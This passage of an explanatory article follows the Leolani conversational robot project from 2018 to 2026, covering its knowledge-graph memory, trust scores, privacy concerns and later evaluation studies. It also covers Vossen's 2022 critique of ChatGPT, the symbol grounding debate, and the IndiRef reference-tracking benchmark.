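The paper also contains no measurements of performance, although Vossen and colleagues wrote that the robot could already understand and generate "a large portion of common language". The robot was a prototype when Computable visited it at a trade fair in Utrecht in the autumn of 2018. Its camera had trouble with backlight, and the demonstrators used a separate microphone because the hall was noisy.

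The team still planned to evaluate the system's performance, add conversational scripts and knowledge, and let the robot infer new facts from stored ones. It had chosen hand-written rules for transparency. Neural chat systems of the time could respond fluently to any input, but their developers could not control or explain the replies, and the conversations produced no explicit knowledge. Scripted systems gave developers control but made conversations rigid. In Leolani, a developer can trace an answer to a triple, and that triple to the speaker and sentence it came from. CLTL published the code, so others could inspect the rules too.

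### Thoughts and places

In 2019 the team added "thoughts", its name for the results of comparing each new triple with everything already in the store. Gaps and conflicts became two types of thought. A third type, overlap, occurs when new information partly matches old information. For example, if Karla says she lives in Paris, the robot may ask whether she knows its friend Tom, who also lives there. Another type, novelty, occurs when a statement, or a person or thing in it, is new to the store.

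The robot can also reason in longer chains. Karla mentions that she likes Scrappy-Doo, a name that is not in the store. The robot asks what that is and learns that it is a dog. DBpedia classifies dogs as mammals, and cats are also mammals, so the robot may ask Karla whether she also likes Felix the cat. The inference is weak, since many dog lovers dislike cats, but the robot only uses it to come up with a question.

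Vossen and colleagues recognized that such a robot might keep asking questions forever. To limit this, they had it choose at random when there were too many possible responses and favor recent information and information about the person present, but it still lacked a sense of relevance.

The 2019 version could report conflicts but not settle them. In its notice of the Utrecht demonstration, Computable had promised that the robot would use algorithms that measure trust to decide who owned a coffee mug if two people claimed it. The 2019 paper describes a trust score for each speaker, but lists its use in conflicts as a future extension.

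The other addition dealt with telling individual objects apart. Face recognition distinguishes Tom from Karla, but object recognition reports only "chair", not which chair. The first version of Leolani used one record for all the chairs it detected, so a claim about one applied to all of them. Creating a new record at every detection would have scattered facts about one chair over dozens of records.

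The team's solution uses places. Each time someone switches the robot on, the software creates a "context", a record of the time, the people and the objects around it, and compares it with earlier ones. For example, it might detect Tom, Gabriela, two chairs and two laptops in Armando's office, and on another day Tom, Karla, two chairs and two laptops. These contexts are similar enough that the software assumes the robot is in the same office, with the same chairs and laptops. If it later detects Tom with one chair and a potted plant, the contexts differ too much, and the robot asks where it is.

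This works better for furniture than for things people carry around. If Sara took her mug to the office, the robot would count it as a second mug until someone said otherwise. But if she called it hers in both places, the software would register a weak conflict, and the robot might ask whether it was the same mug. Contexts also record who was present, which is the kind of information needed for the false-belief story, but the team used them to identify places and objects, not to work out what each person knew.

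The paper gives the first figures on the robot's use. Leolani had collected 296 statements in 164 conversations with 26 people, fewer than two per conversation. The team held these conversations to test the system and did not evaluate their quality, so it was still unclear how well the system performed after the additions of 2019.

### Misunderstanding, trust and gossip

Vossen expected misunderstandings to continue even with better technology. People also mishear each other and make mistakes, he told Computable in 2018, and no machine is perfect. Robots and people would therefore have to talk about each other's errors. A robot that gets stuck should be able to discuss the problem with someone who knows nothing about its software. He also expected people to treat robots too much like humans at first, speaking too fast and expecting too much. Once they knew what the colored lights in Pepper's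 eyes meant, they would use the robot more as an instrument.

He wanted the robot to judge from earlier conversations whether it could trust someone. The 2019 trust score depends on how much a person has talked with the robot, how much the robot has learned from them and how many conflicts they have caused. This score could mislead, because a talkative person whose claims nobody else can check might score well, while someone who corrects another person's mistake causes a conflict.

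In February 2019 Vossen told Computable that a robot in health care could remind patients to take their pills, suggest a walk or ask older people about their past. He insisted that patients must know from the start that they are dealing with a robot. He said Leolani was below the level of a five-year-old and not ready to solve the current problems in care. Researchers at VU Amsterdam later combined Leolani's software with that of a care robot. The university's *A good conversation with Alice the robot* reports tests of the result, Alice 2.0, in several care centers.

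The memory that makes such a robot useful also threatens people's privacy. In 2018 Vossen spoke of a kind of "robot Facebook", since the robot recognizes people by their faces and tries to learn everything about everyone around it. He said that strict rules apply to such data and that he could not simply keep all of it. In 2019 he called Leolani a potential "gossip robot" and proposed that it repeat information only with the permission of the person who supplied it. GRaSP makes this feasible because the store records who supplied each piece of information. But people often supply information about someone else. Under this rule, Lenka could let the robot repeat what she said about Bram's taste in films without anyone asking Bram.

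## 2020 to 2026: robot memory and large language models

The Spinoza program also paid for a follow-up project, "Make Robots Talk and Think", which Vossen coordinated from 2020 to 2024. According to CLTL, two doctoral students worked on it, each choosing a topic within the Leolani project. Vossen also became a principal investigator of the Hybrid Intelligence Centre, a ten-year program in which six Dutch universities develop systems that work with people instead of replacing them. He and his colleague Antske Fokkens coordinate the centre's research on how people and machines can explain to each other what is happening and what they want to achieve. Later papers on Leolani often credit both the Spinoza grant and the centre.

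A machine that works with the same person for weeks has to remember what happened, so much of the new work concerned memory.

### Recording an episode

The first Leolani linked each claim to its speaker and to the exact words in a transcript. EMISSOR, a data format with a set of tools (Báez Santamaría, Baier and colleagues, 2021), extended this to everything the robot sees and hears. It stores images, video, sound and text as parallel streams on one timeline. Software or a human annotator divides each stream into segments, such as a box around a face or a word in a sentence, and attaches an interpretation to each. EMISSOR also records who or what made each interpretation, and when.

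An interpretation can be general, such as "face", or it can be the identifier of a particular person or object. If a box in an image and a name in a sentence have the same identifier, they refer to the same person or object. The resulting triples go into an *episodic knowledge graph*, a growing store that records what an agent heard and saw, from whom and when.

In one example, the camera detects a face that the software cannot match to anyone, so the software creates an entry for an unnamed person. It then recognizes Carl, who asks, "Do you know my daughter Carla?" The software links "my" to Carl and creates an entry for Carla without a face. From the context, it may then conclude that the first face was hers. The robot needs both images and speech because the images do not show that Carla is Carl's daughter, and Carl's question does not show which face is hers.

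The conclusion is still a guess, since the stranger could be a neighbor. The team's released script was also much cruder than the example. It linked a name to the first matching entry in the store, so it can pick the wrong person when the robot knows two people named Carla.

In a second scenario, set in a home for the elderly, Carl says that he cannot find his pillbox. Leolani detects it under the table and tells him, and Carl confirms that he has found it. Until she speaks, the graph records both that Carl does not know where the pillbox is and that the robot has seen it. This comes closer to theory of mind than the dialogues of 2018 did, but the software records that Carl does not know only because he said so. The paper reports no measurements of how often the system gets such cases right.

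### What a conversation leaves behind

Báez Santamaría, Vossen and Baier (2022) also used the graph to evaluate conversations, in *Evaluating Agent Interactions Through Episodic Knowledge Graphs*. They measured the graph that a conversation produced, assuming that an effective conversation produces a rich one. Many automatic scores instead compare a system's reply with one that a person wrote, which penalizes good replies that differ from it.

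Three groups of students each had two conversations with Leolani, after being told what kinds of sentences the robot could process. In 398 turns, about half of them the robot's, the software extracted 119 claims. The students then rated the robot's replies from 1 to 5. The average was 2.73 overall, 3.41 for being understandable and 2.28 for being interesting. Only two of the eight separate averages exceed 3, the middle of the scale, although Báez Santamaría and colleagues wrote that most ratings were above mid-range.

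The transcripts help explain the low scores. Leolani built its questions from labels in its ontology. It asked one student, "Has thomas own object?", and the student answered, "I own object."

Báez Santamaría and colleagues selected 24 of 62 possible graph measures and compared them with the ratings. Sparseness, which relates the number of links in the graph to the number of nodes, correlated best with the overall rating. Its correlation was 0.194, against 0.088 for USR, an existing neural scoring program. Both are weak, since a perfect correlation would be 1, and with 24 measures tested on six conversations, sparseness may have come first by chance. The positive correlation is also puzzling, because the paper describes ratings as rising when sparseness falls, which should make it negative.

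The graph was more useful for diagnosing what went wrong in a conversation. The team let Leolani talk for 298 turns with Blenderbot, a chatbot from Facebook, and extracted only six claims, because Blenderbot kept repeating that it had a dog. The number of mentions per claim rose steeply, a sign of stagnation that software can easily detect. Blenderbot produced 24 claims in 207 turns with Eliza, a program from 1966. Blenderbot's training had included empathetic conversations, and Eliza's prompts about feelings suited it better than Leolani's questions.

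### Learning what to ask

Leolani asked questions based on gaps, conflicts and overlaps in its memory, and in 2019 the robot chose at random when there were too many. In *Knowledge acquisition for dialogue agents using reinforcement learning on graph representations*, Báez Santamaría, Wang and Vossen (2024) tried to replace this random choice with a learned one, using reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out actions and learns from a numerical reward.

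Each agent had one measure of its graph to improve, for example the total number of triples. After every turn, the software looked for eight kinds of pattern around the newest information, including contradictions, missing facts and grounds for trusting the speaker. The agent picked one pattern as the basis for its response and received a reward for the change that followed:

reward = (measure after the exchange / measure before it) − 1.

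If the graph grows from 200 triples to 210, the reward is 0.05. The paper prints the fraction upside down, which would penalize growth. This is probably a mistake, since the text describes an increase as progress.

The agents talked to simulated users instead of people. Each simulated user was a database of facts about the characters in the Harry Potter novels. The agents and users exchanged triples rather than sentences, so errors in understanding or producing language could not interfere. One kind of user had complete knowledge and four kinds had defects. Each agent trained for only eight conversations of 20 turns, and the team averaged three such runs. When a simulated user could not answer a question, it supplied a random fact, which a person would be less likely to do, so the agent could gain knowledge even from a pointless question.

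Learning stabilized for five of the eight measures, but not for the three that stood for completeness, diversity of perspectives and correctness. These three qualities are close to what Vossen wanted from the robot. The agents could learn a stable strategy for changing the shape or size of the graph, but not for finding other opinions or dealing with contradictions.

The five successful agents developed different habits. The agent rewarded for links per node mentioned facts it already had, such as Ginny's red hair, to get the user's opinion, and then judged whether to trust the user. The agent rewarded for total triples asked more questions and avoided such judgments. All five received lower rewards when users had imperfect knowledge.

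The agents' habits made little difference to their final graphs. After a test conversation, the graphs contained between 4,076 and 4,222 triples, and none of the five agents scored highest on the measure used to reward it. The agent trained on links per node scored lowest on that measure. Báez Santamaría and colleagues called the study a proof of concept, and its results hardly support a stronger claim.

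### Extracting facts from talk

When a robot talks with real people, it first has to turn what they say into triples. In *Extracting Triples from Dialogues for Conversational Social Agents* (2024), Vossen, Báez Santamaría and colleagues tested how well software does this. Most earlier tools were built around Wikipedia, where a sentence usually contains a complete fact. In conversation, two speakers often each supply part of a fact. For example, one asks, "Do you have kids?" and the other says no, sadly. The triple (speaker, have, kids) takes its predicate and object from the question, and the denial and regret come from the answer. Some answers are less direct, as when a woman who is asked whether she will watch a new drama tonight replies that she has no time to start a series.

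For one test, the team wrote 331 single sentences and questions. For another, they took three-turn fragments from existing English dialogue collections and marked the triples by hand. They report 941 fragments in one place and 1,117 in another, and used 179 for testing. The table shows how often each method got a complete triple right in the main single-turn tests.

| Method | Statements | Yes-no questions | Questions with "who", "what" etc. |
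|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written grammar | 51.1% | 46.0% | 31.8% |
| Multilingual BERT, trained on the dialogues | 45.5% | 38.1% | 16.7% |
| ALBERT, trained on the dialogues | 27.3% | 38.1% | 18.2% |
| Llama 3.2, given ten examples | 12.5% | 12.7% | 15.2% |
| spaCy sentence parser | 11.4% | 15.9% | 3.0% |
| Stanford OpenIE | 0% | 0% | 0% |

BERT and ALBERT are neural networks that learned from large amounts of text before the team trained them further. Llama 3.2 is a language model from Meta. The 12-rule grammar scored highest partly because the team had tuned it to this test, so Vossen and colleagues treat its score as an upper limit. They did not refine the instructions for Llama, so its low score is poor evidence of what language models can do, especially current ones.

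The methods had the most trouble with predicates, since people can express one relation in many ways. None of the methods got a complete triple right in 34 sentences about family and friends. In 13 sentences about places, the grammar got every triple right and the other methods got none, although BERT found all the subjects. This suggests that some errors came from not producing the exact label the scoring required.

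The results were much worse on the three-turn fragments. The team tested the two trained networks, and the better one, BERT, got 3.3 percent of complete triples right. It identified 68 percent of the subjects, which were often just "I" or "you", but only 26 percent of the objects and 18 percent of the predicates. It got one of 78 cases right when an expression referred back to something mentioned earlier, and two of 101 when the answer left out words from the question.

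Vossen and colleagues expected better results with a robot, because people adapt to it, as the student who owned an object did. They expected worse results with speech, because all the test data were written. Either way, the weakness affects everything built on the graph. Leolani can trace a stored claim to its speaker, but that helps little if the software misinterpreted the sentence or never stored the claim.

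### "A kind of parrot"

The same paper begins by acknowledging that large language models, which learn to predict the next word from vast amounts of text, "excel" at social conversation, "yet the knowledge exchanged remains implicit". Vossen had been much harsher in December 2022, three weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The headline of the university magazine's interview with him, de Jong's *Professor Piek Vossen* (2022), quotes him as calling ChatGPT a waste of time.

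He told de Jong that the model was "a kind of parrot" with no understanding of the world, and that nothing fundamental had changed since earlier versions. He said that a six-year-old was still smarter, though the model had read unimaginably more. He also objected that outsiders could not download it, that it used a great deal of energy and that it would be obsolete in five years because language changes. He admitted that its texts could fool him even in his own field, and he feared that people would turn away from an internet they could no longer trust.

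Language models are now one of the main research themes at Vossen's lab, CLTL. The lab's *Make Robots Talk* page lists a 2022 study on using them to build knowledge bases among the follow-up project's publications.

Vossen's criticism included claims about both ability and grounding. The claim about ability is out of date, because current models write working software and solve mathematical problems that few adults can solve, let alone a six-year-old. He was right that ChatGPT built on its predecessors, but this was a poor predictor of how far the approach would go.

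In the interview, Vossen said that ChatGPT's output "represents nothing" and is not about anything. In slides from 2023, he called the system "not referentially grounded". This claim does not depend on test scores, because on this view a program could write an excellent paragraph about a mug without referring to any mug.

### Can words alone refer?

The psychologist Stevan Harnad, who named the symbol grounding problem in 1990, holds a similar view but takes the success of language models more seriously. In *Language writ large* (2025), he argues that ChatGPT does not understand, and that nobody knows how it can do so much without understanding. His tentative explanation is that language itself, at a very large scale, contains regularities that help the model.

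Harnad distinguishes direct from indirect grounding. Someone who has seen and held cups can learn the word "mug" from a definition, which grounds it indirectly, through words already connected to things. If every word were learned this way, the definitions would be circular, so some words must get their meaning directly, through the senses and action. ChatGPT has only words, and in Harnad's view it depends on the experience of the people who wrote its training texts.

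Harnad accepts Searle's Chinese room as an argument against programs that handle only text, but he does not think it works against robots. Searle could memorize a text program, but memorizing a program would not make him a robot, because seeing and moving are more than computation. Harnad's standard is a robot that nobody can distinguish from a person in what it says and does, though he leaves open whether even that robot would feel anything. Leolani, with its list of object labels, falls far short of this standard.

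The best reply to Harnad's charge that a language model depends on other people's experience starts from how people refer to things. Most people who talk about Aristotle know of him only through words, and many who talk about elms could not tell one from a beech. In the 1970s Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam argued that such words still refer, because speakers take them over from others in a chain that leads back to the man or the trees. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen have argued that a language model may belong to the same chain, since its words come from people who used them about things. If so, Harnad's charge would also apply to much of human vocabulary. The dispute is over whether a speaker can depend on others for every word, and whether a model has anything like the intention to use a word as others do.

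There is also evidence that text can carry more structure than the closed-world diagnosis allowed. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small network only on lists of moves in the board game Othello and found that it had formed an internal representation of the board. The result shows that prediction can lead a network to model what the symbols describe, although a kitchen is far messier than a board of 64 squares. Many current models also learn from images and sound, so they are not limited to words, but a recorded image still lacks the action that Harnad requires.

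These replies work best for the general word "mug" and for famous names. Sara's blue mug appears in no training text, so to refer to it, a model has to rely on what Sara says or shows and then keep track of the mug during the conversation. Researchers can test at least whether the model keeps track of it.

### Keeping track of the sofa

In *Frame of Reference* (2026), Mohapatra, Charlot and colleagues tested this with a benchmark called IndiRef. They built on work by Jaap Kruijt and Vossen, who had shown in 2022 that people often use a relation, such as the shop where someone bought a phone, to refer to things they have already discussed.

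The 400 questions concern two collections of recorded dialogues. In one, two players move through different rooms and try to meet, each seeing only their own location. In the other, two people compare slightly different pictures. One question might be what color the sofa was in the second house "I" visited. Several sofas appear in the dialogue, so matching the word "sofa" is not enough to find the right one, and the answer changes if "I" becomes "you". People answered 87.5 percent correctly in a check of the benchmark.

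Mohapatra and colleagues gave five open models the entire dialogue. The best score for any type of question was 58 percent, on spatial relations between things in the rooms. On facts that the speakers had only implied, no model scored above 40 percent for the rooms or 28 percent for the pictures. The models often merged what the two speakers had said and confused "your" with "mine", which in Vossen's terms are errors of both identity and perspective.

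Some of these scores were easy to improve. When the researchers added examples and told an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to keep the speakers apart, its score on questions about order in time rose from 38 to 60 percent for the rooms. Further training on artificial dialogues gave similar results. All five models were fairly small, with 2 to 32 billion parameters, and none was a leading model even when the study appeared. The scores therefore do not show that the strongest models of late 2026 fail in this way.

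The study is also relevant to Leolani's kind of memory. Long histories may not fit into a model's input, so Mohapatra and colleagues compared several ways of condensing them. One was a structured record of things, their properties and relations, and who had mentioned them, much like an episodic knowledge graph. For the rooms, this record did better than summaries or excerpts on most types of question. It did slightly better than the full dialogue on order in time and implied facts, but worse on spatial relations and the properties of things. For the pictures, even a plain summary scored higher than the structured record by keyword matching, because the record tended to merge the two similar images into one.

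Mohapatra and colleagues then tried to train the model to write better records by rewarding it whenever another part of the system used them to answer correctly, but performance got worse. The reward could not distinguish a bad record from a good one that the system had misread. When the record format was not fixed, accuracy fell to 8 percent or less.
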